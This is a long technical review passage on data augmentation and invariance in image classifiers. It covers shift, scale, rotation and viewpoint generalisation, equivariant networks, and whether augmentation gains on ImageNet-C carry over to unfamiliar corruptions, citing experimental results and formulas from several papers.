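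In one test, they shrank each image so that its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background of 224 by 224 pixels and moved it by one pixel. The one-pixel shift changed the predicted class for up to about 30% of the images. When the shrunken image was nearly as large as the network's usual input, the share was about 10%.

Random crops did not prevent this, even though they make a network as likely to receive an image during training as the same image shifted by one pixel. Azulay and Weiss argue that the network learns to ignore shifts only for images similar to its training images. Photographers tend to centre their subjects and fill the frame. In ImageNet, for example, nearly all pictures of Tibetan terriers are centred close-ups of the face. A network can reach zero training error by ignoring shifts of such close-ups, without learning anything about a small terrier in the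 corner of a picture.

To test this explanation, they used ResNet-50 features to measure how similar each test image was to its ten nearest training images. This time they applied the one-pixel shift to ordinary crops, as used in training. The prediction almost never changed for the most typical images, but changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. The augmentation was the same for all images, so the protection depended on the image as well as the transformation.

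Azulay and Weiss also trained one CIFAR-10 network on images shrunk and moved around on a black background, and another on enlarged and cropped images. Each network became less sensitive to shifts, but mainly at the image sizes it had trained on.

### Why random crops make objects look larger

Random cropping also changes how large objects appear, so their apparent size differs between training and testing. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) analysed this difference in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*. Training resizes each random crop to 224 by 224 pixels, whereas testing usually resizes the whole photograph to 256 pixels on the shorter side and keeps the central 224 by 224.

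Take a square photograph, 500 pixels wide, of a dog 200 pixels wide. At test time the dog is 200 × 256/500 = 102 pixels wide. In training, its width depends on the crop:

- With the whole photograph, it is 200 × 224/500 = 90 pixels.
- With a crop of a quarter of the area, 250 pixels on each side, it is 200 × 224/250 = 179 pixels.
- With the smallest crop, 8% of the area, it would be 317 pixels, so only part of the dog fits.

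If the crop covers a fraction *a* of the area, the ratio of the two apparent sizes is

$$\frac{\text{size in testing}}{\text{size in training}} = \sqrt{a}\;\frac{256}{224}$$

With *a* drawn evenly between 0.08 and 1, the ratio averages about 0.8. On average, an object therefore looks about a fifth smaller in testing than in training, and at the extreme it looks only a third as large.

Touvron and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 at 224 pixels and tested it on larger inputs, which makes objects larger too. Accuracy rose from 77.0% at 224 pixels to 78.4% at 288, then fell to 76.6% at 448. The best size is close to 280 pixels (224/0.8), which cancels the average mismatch in object size between training and testing. Larger inputs also contain more detail, which could explain some of the gain. But extra detail in the test images can't explain why training at 160 pixels gave better results than training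 at 224 when the test size was fixed at 224.

A larger input also changes the statistics of the signals reaching the network's last layers. Touvron and colleagues corrected for this by briefly retraining those layers at the test size, which raised the same ResNet-50 to 79.8% accuracy at 320 pixels. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) describes the same mismatch in networks trained to work at several resolutions. Training at all the resolutions together helped these networks at high resolutions and hurt them at the lowest, and both effects weakened when the mismatch was smaller.

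The usual test size is inside the trained range. By the formula above, about a quarter of the training crops make objects look even smaller. The network still did better when objects were closer to the middle of the range, so random crops had made it tolerant of different sizes but not fully invariant to them.

### Sizes outside the trained range

Jansson and Lindeberg (2021), in *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks*, tested larger changes in size. They rescaled MNIST's handwritten digits to between half and eight times their original size and placed them in images of 112 by 112 pixels. A standard convolutional network trained on a single size lost much of its accuracy when the digits differed from that size by more than a factor of about 1.4.

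They then trained the same network on sizes spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 4. If the network had learned a general rule about size, it should also have improved on sizes outside that range. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Its last three rows are for scale-channel networks, which process several resized copies of each image.

| Network and training sizes | Tested on ½ to 1 | Tested on 1 to 4 | Tested on 4 to 8 |
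|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, size 1 | 88.3 | 50.8 | 11.9 |
| Standard, size 4 | 11.5 | 54.4 | 82.6 |
| Standard, sizes 1 to 4 | 88.2 | 99.1 | 74.0 |
| Scale channels, averaged, size 1 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 90.8 |
| Scale channels, averaged, sizes 1 to 4 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 96.5 |
| Scale channels, concatenated, size 1 | 80.8 | 48.6 | 4.6 |

Training on many sizes gave the standard network 99.1% accuracy inside the trained range. On digits smaller than size 1, it was no better than the network trained only on size 1, and on digits larger than size 4, it was worse than the network trained only on size 4. The averages slightly overstate its accuracy outside the range, because each outer column includes the size at the edge of the range.

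Some of the largest digits don't fit in the image, but this explains only a small share of the standard network's errors, because the best scale-channel network reached 96.5% accuracy on the same images.

MNIST digits are much simpler than photographs, and the standard network was small, with about 90,000 parameters. Still, the experiment isolates the effect of size unusually well because nothing else changes. Its results are consistent with Azulay and Weiss's on CIFAR-10, where augmentation also helped mainly at the sizes used in training.

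### Building the symmetry into the network

The scale-channel networks did well because their structure, and not their training data, makes them treat different sizes alike. Such a network is equivariant, which means that transforming the input changes its internal features in a predictable way. If *T* is a transformation of the image *x* and Φ computes the features, then

$$\Phi(Tx) = T'\,\Phi(x)$$

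where *T′* is a matching transformation of the features that doesn't depend on the image. Invariance is the special case in which *T′* changes nothing. A classifier usually needs equivariant layers followed by a step that discards the transformation.

Jansson and Lindeberg's network makes copies of the image at 17 sizes, passes each through the same small network Φ and averages the outputs:

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{17}\sum_{i=1}^{17}\Phi(S_{s_i}x)$$

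Here *S*ₛ resizes the image by a factor *s*, and each factor is about 1.19 times the one before. If an object becomes 1.19 times larger, each resized copy looks like the next larger copy did before. The outputs shift by one place, so their average changes only because of the two copies at the ends.

This holds whatever the weights of Φ are, so it applies to every class and to patterns the network has never received. This is why a scale-channel network trained only on size 1 could reach 99.3% on sizes from 1 to 4. Augmentation does not guarantee this, because it only trains the network to behave correctly on the training images.

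The final step is essential. In the concatenated version, Jansson and Lindeberg fed all the outputs into a further layer with a separate weight for each copy, instead of averaging them. The network then generalised no better than a standard one, because training on a single size gave that layer no useful information about the other sizes, and so the output wasn't invariant even though the earlier layers were equivariant.

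The guarantee also depends on assumptions that real images and networks break:

- The copies cover a limited range of sizes, and an image has limited resolution. On rescaled CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels wide, Jansson and Lindeberg's networks lost accuracy at new sizes, though considerably less than a standard network.
- Many networks skip positions to save computation. An ordinary convolution applies the same filter everywhere, so shifting the image shifts the features, and averaging over all positions removes the shift. But if a layer keeps only every second position, it can record a feature at position 10 and miss the same feature at position 11.
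- The symmetry may be wrong for the task, as full rotation invariance is for the digits 6 and 9. Azulay and Weiss warn that forcing invariance on every possible input may reduce accuracy when most photographs follow the same conventions.

Convolutional networks are sensitive to one-pixel shifts, even though their design seems to rule this out, because they skip positions as they process an image. Azulay and Weiss calculate that one of their networks, InceptionResNetV2, keeps only every 60th position in each direction by its last layers. Exact invariance therefore holds for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

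Blurring the features before skipping positions only partly removes a network's sensitivity to shifts. Azulay and Weiss give an example with two signals that differ only by a shift. After blurring and skipping, they become (0, 4, 4, 0) and (1, 6, 1, 0). Both add up to 8, so a sum over positions still ignores the shift. But if the next step keeps only values above 5, as the thresholds inside a network can do, the sums become 0 and 6. In networks with such blurring, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of predictions on shrunken images.

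When Azulay and Weiss removed the skipping altogether, a CIFAR-10 network became perfectly invariant to shifts, even for images at sizes it had never trained on. It was about 80% accurate, similar to the ordinary version. This method takes too much computation to be practical for large images.

### Invariance learned on some classes only

A network that learns a symmetry from its training data may not apply it to every class, as it would if the symmetry were built in. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* using Kuzushiji-49, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They rotated each training image once by a random angle and made the classes very unequal in size, with 4,828 examples in the largest and 5 in the smallest. A network that had learned to ignore rotation in general should ignore it in the small classes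 too.

To measure invariance, they compared the class probabilities *P* for an image *x* with those for a transformed version *x′*:

$$\text{eKLD} = E_{x,x'}\left[\sum_j P(j\mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(j\mid x)}{P(j\mid x')}\right]$$

The value is 0 if the transformation changes nothing. If it changed the probabilities for two classes from 90% and 10% to 50% each, the value for that image would be 0.37.

The networks were much less invariant on small classes than on large ones. The same was true when Zhou and colleagues varied background brightness or stroke thickness instead of the angle. Showing the small classes more often reduced the gap but didn't close it, because repeating the same five images adds no new angles.

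Small classes also have fewer different characters to learn from, which alone could have caused the result. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a second dataset with five original images per class, where larger classes had more transformed versions of their five originals. Invariance still depended on class size, so the number of transformations seen for a class matters even when the number of originals is the same.

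Even the smallest classes had a few rotated examples, so the experiment did not quite test classes with no rotated images in training, which would presumably do no better. Developers can easily solve the problem for rotation by rotating the images of every class. It is harder to solve for variation that no simple program can imitate, such as a change of background or weather.

To remedy this, Zhou and colleagues trained a generative model on the whole dataset to produce such variation, then used it to augment the small classes. For German traffic signs, this raised the accuracy averaged over classes from 77.3% to 81.4%. It brought no improvement on iNaturalist, a much larger collection of animal and plant photographs with 8,142 classes. They didn't use it for rotation, because they knew of no generative model of this type that had learned to rotate images.

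### New viewpoints and other kinds of change

Ordinary augmentation can't simulate a change of viewpoint. Walking around a car reveals surfaces that were hidden before, and rotating or cropping a photograph of the front can't produce a photograph of the back. Networks therefore have to learn viewpoint changes from varied images.

In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) studied whether networks can recognise an object from an angle at which they never saw it in training. One of their datasets contains computer-generated street scenes with five car models, each seen from five ranges of angles between front and side, which makes 25 combinations. They left five of these combinations out of training. For example, the networks never saw one of the models from the side, but they saw it from other angles and saw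 other models from the side. The networks had to identify both the model and the viewpoint.

As training included more combinations, accuracy on the missing ones improved substantially, even though the total number of training images stayed the same. Accuracy on the familiar combinations fell somewhat because the task had become more varied. Madan and colleagues ruled out the possibility that accuracy on the missing combinations improved only because the training viewpoints were now closer to them. They added the most similar viewpoints first and increasingly distant ones later, and accuracy still rose.

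The same pattern held when networks trained only on front-to-side views of car models were tested on side-to-back views. It also held for photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. So networks can generalise to new viewpoints to some extent if they were trained on many objects from many sides.

The design of the network mattered too. Two separate networks, one for the car model and one for the viewpoint, did much better on new combinations than one network that shared its layers between the tasks. On familiar combinations, the shared network was equal or slightly better. Madan and colleagues suggest that separate networks make it easier for individual units to respond to a car model and ignore the viewpoint. They score how well a unit does this with

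$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat a-\bar a}{\hat a+\bar a}\,\bigl(1-(a_{\max}-a_{\min})\bigr)}$$

where *â* is the unit's average response to its preferred model, *ā* its average response to the others, and *a*ₘₐₓ and *a*ₘᵢₙ its highest and lowest responses to the preferred model across viewpoints. A unit with *â* = 0.9, *ā* = 0.3 and responses between 0.8 and 1 would score 0.63. Scores rose along with accuracy on new combinations, although this correlation doesn't prove that such units cause the improvement.

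Making a network invariant to one kind of change generally doesn't make it invariant to another. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) used artificial images to control which transformations each task contained. When a network moved to a new task, a match between the transformations in the two tasks mattered much more than the number of training images, the architecture or the similarity of the classes.

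*VIGOR* (2026) reports a similar limit for agents that learn to act from camera images. Their training varied the scene's appearance, such as its colours, lighting and background, but never rotated the camera. When the camera was rotated during testing, performance dropped sharply for every method.

### Tests from 2026

Recent work has improved the networks with built-in symmetries more than it has extended what augmentation can do. In *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026) prove scale invariance for a deeper type of network, whose accuracy is closer to that of modern residual networks such as ResNet. Trained at a single size and tested over a fourfold range of sizes, it generalised well, including on STL-10, whose photographs are larger and more detailed than those in CIFAR-10. They write that ordinary networks generally do very poorly on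 such tests, and that it is unclear how well augmentation would work over wide ranges of size.

*EquiVLA* (2026) tests rotation in robot control, using models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. On ten simulated tasks, a model without built-in symmetry succeeded 83.4% of the time in the original orientation, 25.0% after a rotation of 10 degrees, and almost never at 25 degrees. A version with built-in symmetry (approximate rotation equivariance) still lost performance, but more slowly, and averaged 43.7% over angles from −25 to +25 degrees. This is a harder test than classification, because the robot has to adapt its movements to the rotation, while the correct label for a rotated image stays the same.

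Large pretrained models also retain information about rotation. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) gave a linear classifier the features of an upright and a rotated handwritten character and tested whether it could pick the correct angle from nine options. With features from four widely used image encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, the classifier was right 78% to 93% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. If the features were fully rotation-invariant, it could have done no better than chance. A model built on these encoders can still classify rotated objects correctly, because a later layer can ignore the angle.

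Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, often fail to use this information. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) asked such models how far an object had been turned. GPT-4o gave 0, 90 or 180 degrees in 82.0% of its answers, and the newer GPT-5.4 did so in 68.9%. Estimating an angle is a different skill from recognising an object at that angle, so these results don't show how well large models would label objects at unfamiliar angles.

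## Do augmentations help only against corruptions that resemble them?

Training on shifted images can improve a network's accuracy on blurred ones. Mintun and colleagues trained several CIFAR-10 networks, each on a single kind of alteration. They blended randomly altered copies of each training image, as AugMix does, then tested the networks on motion blur, which none had trained on. Networks trained on shifted, sheared or rotated copies made far fewer errors than a network trained on clean images, while those trained on colour changes did no better than it.

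The likely reason is that overlaying several shifted copies of a picture makes it look blurred. The training images therefore already contained something very close to motion blur, even though it counted as an unseen corruption under the usual rule. If augmentation generally works this way, a good score on ImageNet-C mainly shows that the augmentations resemble its 15 corruptions, and is a poor guide to performance on other corruptions.

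### Measuring resemblance

To test this idea on more than one corruption, Mintun and colleagues needed a number for how much two alterations resemble each other. Comparing pixels doesn't work, because two noisy copies of the same photograph differ at almost every pixel. They used the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with only standard augmentation. If *f̂*(*x*) is the list of values in that layer for an image *x*, the feature of a transformation *t* is

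$$f(t) = E_x\,[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)]$$

A transformation's features are the average change it causes in the layer over a fixed sample of images. Two transformations are similar if their features are close together.

An augmentation method produces many different transformations, so there is more than one way to measure its distance from a corruption. The simplest is the distance between the average feature of the augmentations *a* and the average feature of the corruption *c*. Mintun and colleagues instead propose the minimal sample distance, which is the distance from the corruption to the nearest of many sampled augmentations:

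$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a\in A}\,\lVert f(a) - E_c[f(c)]\rVert$$

The mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, on which they had found that a little exposure is enough, shows why the nearest sample is the better guide. Suppose a share *p* of the training images get impulse noise, with average feature μ₁, and the rest get motion blur, with average feature μ₂. The distance between the average of the mixture and the average of impulse noise is

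$$\lVert p\mu_1 + (1-p)\mu_2 - \mu_1\rVert = (1-p)\,\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert$$

At *p* = 1%, this distance is 99% of what it is for training on motion blur alone, so it doesn't reflect how much the impulse noise helps. The minimal sample distance is small, because 100,000 samples from the mixture include about 1,000 with impulse noise. This is consistent with the network's low error, which Mintun and colleagues attribute to its ability to memorise rare examples.

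A method's minimal sample distance doesn't get worse if the method also produces thousands of irrelevant images. This is deliberate, because a method meant to protect against unknown corruptions should not match any single one too closely.

### Results from 512 training schemes

AugMix builds its images from nine basic operations, five geometric and four that change colour. Mintun and colleagues trained a network on every subset of the nine, which gives 2⁹ = 512 schemes, and tested each network on CIFAR-10-C. For each corruption, they calculated the rank correlation between distance and error. A value of 1 would mean that the schemes fall in the same order by distance as by error, and 0 would mean that the two orders are unrelated.

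The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions and highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). The three exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suspect that their features represent brightness poorly because it is a single property that varies a lot from image to image. Nearly all the networks also had similar errors on brightness, roughly 6% to 7.5%, so there was little variation to predict. For comparison, Mintun and colleagues tested the distance between averages, which was usually a poor predictor of error.

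Published augmentation methods mostly followed the same pattern. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a square of the image, was close to the noise corruptions and to glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels and so produces something like noise. This similarity may be why noise training also helped against glass blur in the ImageNet experiments of Rusak and colleagues. AutoAugment, which includes contrast changes and blurring, was close to contrast and defocus blur. Fog was an exception, because AutoAugment's distance from fog did not predict its error on fog.

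### Is resemblance the cause?

The correlation is weaker evidence than 512 networks might suggest, because the augmentation schemes are overlapping subsets of only nine operations and so are far from independent. Adding operations to a scheme also tends to bring its nearest sample closer to any given corruption, while giving the network more varied images. The lower error might therefore come from the variety rather than the smaller distance.

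But variety alone can't explain why the benefits were so specific in the motion blur experiment, and the distances were specific too. Solarising an image can insert bright pixels, as impulse noise does. Adding it to a scheme brought the scheme much closer to impulse noise but hardly changed its distance from motion blur. Adding horizontal shifts brought the scheme much closer to motion blur instead.

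In a more direct test, Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 transformations from AugMix and sorted them by distance from the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. They trained networks on only the nearest transformations, only the farthest or a random selection. Training on about 100 of the nearest beat ordinary AugMix training, which would have used about 5 million. With random selection, matching ordinary AugMix took about 1,000. Using only the nearest lowered the error by about one percentage point, and using only the farthest raised it by about five.

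This is better evidence that distance is the cause, because the experimenters chose the distance themselves. It isn't conclusive, since the farthest transformations may also be the most extreme, and extreme images could be less useful for other reasons. The difference between one point and five also means that a developer loses little by showing the network helpful images less often, as long as some remain. This leaves room for augmentations that resemble other corruptions.

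Part of the benefit may come from adjusting the network's batch normalisation layers, which is simpler than learning to recognise altered images. Mintun and colleagues took a network trained on clean images and reset only the averages in these layers to match the augmented images. Its errors on corrupted images still correlated strongly with the distance between augmentation and corruption, though less strongly than after full training.

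The analysis is also weaker because it relies on one network's features. When Mintun and colleagues replaced the classifier with a VGG network, an older convolutional design, most correlations fell slightly, and the one for brightness dropped to 0.08. The overall pattern was the same, but both networks were trained on CIFAR-10.

### Corruptions chosen to be unfamiliar

If resemblance explains the gains on ImageNet-C, the gains should shrink on corruptions that look different from the augmentations. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar") to check this. They started with 30 new corruptions, including warps, blurs, colour distortions and patterns that hide part of the picture. They adapted these from image filters and noise generators available online, and gave each one ten severities.

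The corruptions farthest from ImageNet-C would probably also have been the hardest, so they drew 100,000 candidate sets of ten corruptions and kept only those on which an ordinary network's average error was within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C. For each set, they measured the distance from every new corruption to the nearest one in ImageNet-C and averaged the results. They then chose the ten corruption types that contributed most to these distances. They used only networks with standard augmentation for the selection, and fixed the procedure before looking at how other augmentation methods performed.

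The new corruptions include sparkles, concentric waves, cloudy noise patterns, checkerboards that cover parts of the picture, and distortions like those caused by light passing through water. CIFAR-10-C̄ uses a separate selection of corruptions for small images.

The table shows by how many percentage points each method reduced the error of a ResNet-50 trained with standard augmentation, calculated from the published averages. That network's error was 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C̄.

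| Training | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| Adversarial noise* | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment* | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix* | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

\* Published networks with different training settings from the baseline.

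Stylized-ImageNet replaces the textures of photographs with those of paintings, and DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through altered neural networks. Every method lost part of its gain, but the losses differed greatly. Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed almost equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix kept nearly five times as much of its gain. The methods ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10-C̄, where AutoAugment kept 80% of its gain, AugMix 70% and Patch Gaussian 33%.

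The gains of the last three networks are less certain because the different training settings may themselves have raised or lowered the error. The settings matter less for the drop from one test set to the other, which compares each network with itself.

ImageNet-C̄ might also be harder for any robust network, whatever made it robust. To check this, Mintun and colleagues tested five published models that do not rely mainly on augmentation, including a vision transformer and a network trained on a large collection of loosely labelled images. The models' errors on ImageNet-C̄ differed from those on ImageNet-C by −3.4 to +1.1 points, with no consistent rise, so greater difficulty is an unlikely explanation. One of the five, Noisy Student, does use augmentation alongside other training methods, but its error rose by only 0.1 points.

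### Where the remaining gains come from

More than half of the gain from AugMix and DeepAugment remained on ImageNet-C̄, which seems to show that they protect against unfamiliar corruptions. The results for individual corruptions are less encouraging. The largest improvements were on blue sample noise, which scatters dark pixels over the image. Mintun and colleagues point out that this is much like impulse noise, which scatters bright pixels, and that their distance measure may be wrong to place the two far apart. Gains were also large on single-frequency noise and concentric sine waves, which both add regular wave patterns to the image.

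The next table gives the average gain in percentage points for these corruptions and for the remaining seven.

| Training | Blue sample noise | Two wave patterns | Other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 13.8 | −0.8 | 1.1 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 13.9 | 7.5 | −1.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.3 | 2.5 | −0.3 |
| AugMix | 25.4 | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial noise | 32.8 | 11.8 | −2.6 |
| DeepAugment | 26.9 | 19.1 | 0.2 |
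| DeepAugment with AugMix | 33.7 | 23.0 | 2.0 |

No method gained more than two points on the other seven corruptions, and three methods did worse than the baseline. Grouping corruptions after seeing the results makes it easy to find a pattern, so these averages are only suggestive. Still, blue sample noise alone accounts for nearly half of AugMix's gain on ImageNet-C̄. A benchmark with slightly different corruptions could have shown almost no transfer, or much more.

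Patch Gaussian was even more uneven on CIFAR-10-C̄. It cut the error on blue sample noise from 42.9% to 9.0%, but raised the error on transverse chromatic aberration, which pulls the colour channels apart, from 42.9% to 59.5%.

### Resemblance without the same features

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure resemblance without any feature space. They train one network on corruption 1, another on corruption 2 and a third on clean images, then test each network on both corruptions. Let *R*ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the accuracy on corruption *j*, divided by clean accuracy, of the network trained on corruption *i*, with *i* = 0 for the network trained on clean images. The overlapping score is

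$$O = \max\left\{0,\;\frac12\left(\frac{R_2^{(1)}-R_2^{(0)}}{R_2^{(2)}-R_2^{(0)}}+\frac{R_1^{(2)}-R_1^{(0)}}{R_1^{(1)}-R_1^{(0)}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the test corruption itself. If training on noise brings 60% of the possible gain on blur, and training on blur brings 40% of the possible gain on noise, the score is 0.5.

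Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped considerably in experiments on a 100-class version of ImageNet, and the overlap scores were very similar for two network designs. Laugros and colleagues also found two new corruptions that did not overlap with any of the 15 in ImageNet-C. One replaces the edges of the image with a plain border, and the other covers a random square of the image.

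Because this score defines resemblance by transfer, it can't explain why transfer happens. But it does predict that networks made robust to ImageNet-C by other training methods will have no special protection against borders and obstructions. Laugros and colleagues tested this on four published networks. The table gives corruption errors relative to AlexNet, where lower is better.

| Network | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
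|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| Adversarial noise | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

Three of the four networks did worse than the standard network on both new corruptions. All four improved much more on the eight ImageNet-C corruptions that overlap most (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) than on the other seven. An average over the 15 corruptions therefore counts protection against one group of related distortions several times. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) uses the overlapping score to build test sets that avoid this imbalance.

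*PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) also supports a link between resemblance and robustness, this time using features from SimCLRv2, a network trained without labels. The paper's augmentation method, also called PRIME, combines random filters, smooth warps and colour changes. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the researchers made 100 altered versions and measured how close the nearest one's features came to those of each corrupted version of the same photograph. The average distance, in thousandths, was 25.4 for the clean photographs, 17.5 for AugMix and 7.7 for PRIME. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was 38.1% with standard training, 48.3% with AugMix and 55.0% with PRIME.

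This comparison includes only two augmentation methods, so the matching order could be a coincidence. The blur results fit the same explanation, though. AugMix's images resembled the blur corruptions more than PRIME's did, and models trained with AugMix were also more accurate on several of them. On CIFAR-10, for example, accuracy on defocus blur was 94.1% with AugMix and 92.6% with PRIME.

PRIME also shows that an augmentation can resemble a corruption its designers left out. It adds no noise, but mixing colour changes with the clean image creates noise-like speckles. Training on colour changes alone raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on the noise corruptions from 27.3% to 67.4% on the 100-class ImageNet. However, visual resemblance doesn't reliably predict which corruptions an augmentation will help with. Random filters alone raised accuracy on noise to 60.7%, a much larger gain than on blur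 or weather, although Modas and colleagues' examples of filtered images look like frost, fog and changes in brightness or contrast.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In recent tests, most augmentation methods gained less on unfamiliar corruptions than on familiar ones, but some gained more. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* reports results on both kinds of corruption for small images. The table gives the accuracy gains, in percentage points, over training with only flips and crops. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

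| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C̄ | TinyImageNet-C | TinyImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 15.0 | 12.0 | 11.5 | 3.0 |
| TrivialAugment | 15.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 | 6.4 |
| Stylised synthetic images with TrivialAugment | 19.8 | 15.6 | 24.6 | 13.7 |
| Random Erasing | 1.3 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 3.1 | 9.8 | 5.7 | 7.1 |

On the newer corruptions, AugMix kept 80% of its gain for CIFAR-10 but only about a quarter for TinyImageNet. Random Erasing, which blanks out part of an image, gained six times as much on CIFAR-10-C̄ as on CIFAR-10-C. Mixup and CutMix, which blend two images or paste part of one into another, also gained more on CIFAR-10-C̄. A plausible reason is that these augmentations resemble some of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C̄, such as checkerboards, lines and sparkles that hide parts of the picture. CIFAR-10-C has few corruptions of this kind. Average scores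 can't confirm this explanation, but they show that the newer corruptions aren't harder for every augmentation to protect against.

A method can gain less on ImageNet-C̄ than on ImageNet-C even if it doesn't make the training images resemble ImageNet-C. Yang and colleagues' method freezes or resets a network's early layers and doesn't alter the images. They combined each of these two versions with five standard training methods on ImageNet. All ten combinations lowered the corruption error on ImageNet-C, but six raised it on ImageNet-C̄. With AutoAugment, for instance, freezing the early layers lowered the error on ImageNet-C from 73.2 to 70.6 but raised it on ImageNet-C̄ from 76.9 to 78.6.

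Clean accuracy fell by about two points in most of these combinations, which explains some of the increase. Frequency may explain more of it, because the method mainly reduced errors at middle and high frequencies, and Mintun and colleagues think ImageNet-C̄ contains fewer high-frequency corruptions than ImageNet-C. They make the same point about Stylized-ImageNet, whose images don't look like any of the corruptions in either set. Any method that favours some frequencies over others, with or without augmentation, could lose part of its gain in this way.

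*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* offers a rival explanation in which resemblance plays no part. It argues that an augmentation protects against all kinds of shift if it often produces images very close to the original, because the network then settles into a flatter minimum. On CIFAR-100, AugMix produced many such images, while DeepAugment and style transfer produced almost none. The theory limits the error on shifted images to the sum of the training error, a term that shrinks as the augmentations cover a wider neighbourhood of the original, and

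$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Div}(D,T) = \sup_A\,|P_D(A) - P_T(A)|$$

This last term is the largest difference between the probabilities that the clean distribution *D* and the shifted distribution *T* assign to the same set of images *A*. It is near 1 when clean and shifted images are easy to tell apart, as they are under strong noise, and the theory then allows an error of 100%. The term also doesn't depend on the augmentation, so it can't explain why AugMix gained 25 points on blue sample noise and nothing on plasma noise.

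The distance between an altered image and the original doesn't show how the image was changed. A slightly shifted image and a slightly noisy one can be equally far from the original but differ from it in very different ways. Both explanations could still be partly right. Training on images close to the originals might help a little against corruptions in general, while the large gains on particular corruptions might come from training on images that resemble them.

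### Splitting the corruptions as well as the images

Mintun and colleagues compare the search for robust augmentations to a learning problem in which the augmentations are the training set and the corruptions are the test set. Both sets are small, since many augmentation methods combine only about ten basic operations and ImageNet-C has 15 corruption types. A researcher who tries twenty methods and publishes the one with the best ImageNet-C score has, in effect, fitted the method to those 15 corruptions, even without training on any of them.

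They propose dividing the corruptions into validation and test sets that do not resemble each other. Researchers would use the validation corruptions to develop a method and the test corruptions only to measure the final result. Both sets could use the same photographs, since the aim is to test the method on new kinds of distortion. ImageNet-C's validation corruptions are too similar to its test corruptions for this purpose.

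ImageNet-C̄ is a better candidate, but although its corruptions differ from those in ImageNet-C, some may still resemble an augmentation. One, for example, removes squares from the image in a checkerboard pattern, much like Random Erasing, which removes rectangles from training images. A fair test therefore also has to compare the held-out corruptions with the augmentations of the method under study.

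*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) follows a similar principle. It trains a classifier to detect abnormal images and tests it on zoomed-out images and on images with altered brightness. One version trains with augmentations that cover both changes. The other excludes more than the exact matches, leaving out zooming and all adjustments of brightness, contrast, tone and sharpness. The first version scores higher on unaltered images, but the paper bases its conclusions about robustness on the second. That version still trains on blur and noise, which the paper acknowledges may contribute to its robustness.

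## Does a wider mix of augmentations generalise better?

A network trained on a single distortion can learn details specific to it, such as the exact strength of its noise. When the distortions keep changing, learning such details doesn't help, and the network may have to rely on features that survive almost any change. Hendrycks and colleagues give this reason for the variety in AugMix. Training on noise reduces accuracy on fog and contrast corruptions, and Yin and colleagues suggest varied augmentation as a remedy.

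Variety could also help simply because a wide mix of alterations is more likely than a narrow one to include something close to the test corruption. Such overlap and a general tolerance of corruption would both raise scores on ImageNet-C, but only the general tolerance would protect a network against a corruption unlike anything in the mix.

### AutoAugment

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018), in *AutoAugment*, had a search program choose the augmentations. It picks from 16 operations, among them shears, shifts, rotations and changes of colour, contrast and sharpness. Two operations in sequence make a sub-policy. Each operation has one of 11 probabilities and one of 10 strengths, so there are (16 × 10 × 11)², or about 3.1 million, possible sub-policies. The search works as follows:

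1. A small network, the controller, proposes a policy of five sub-policies.
2. A small image classifier trains with this policy, which applies one of the five sub-policies at random to each image.
3. The classifier's accuracy on held-out clean images serves as a reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts the controller so that it proposes better policies.
4. After about 15,000 proposals, the five best policies are joined into one with 25 sub-policies.

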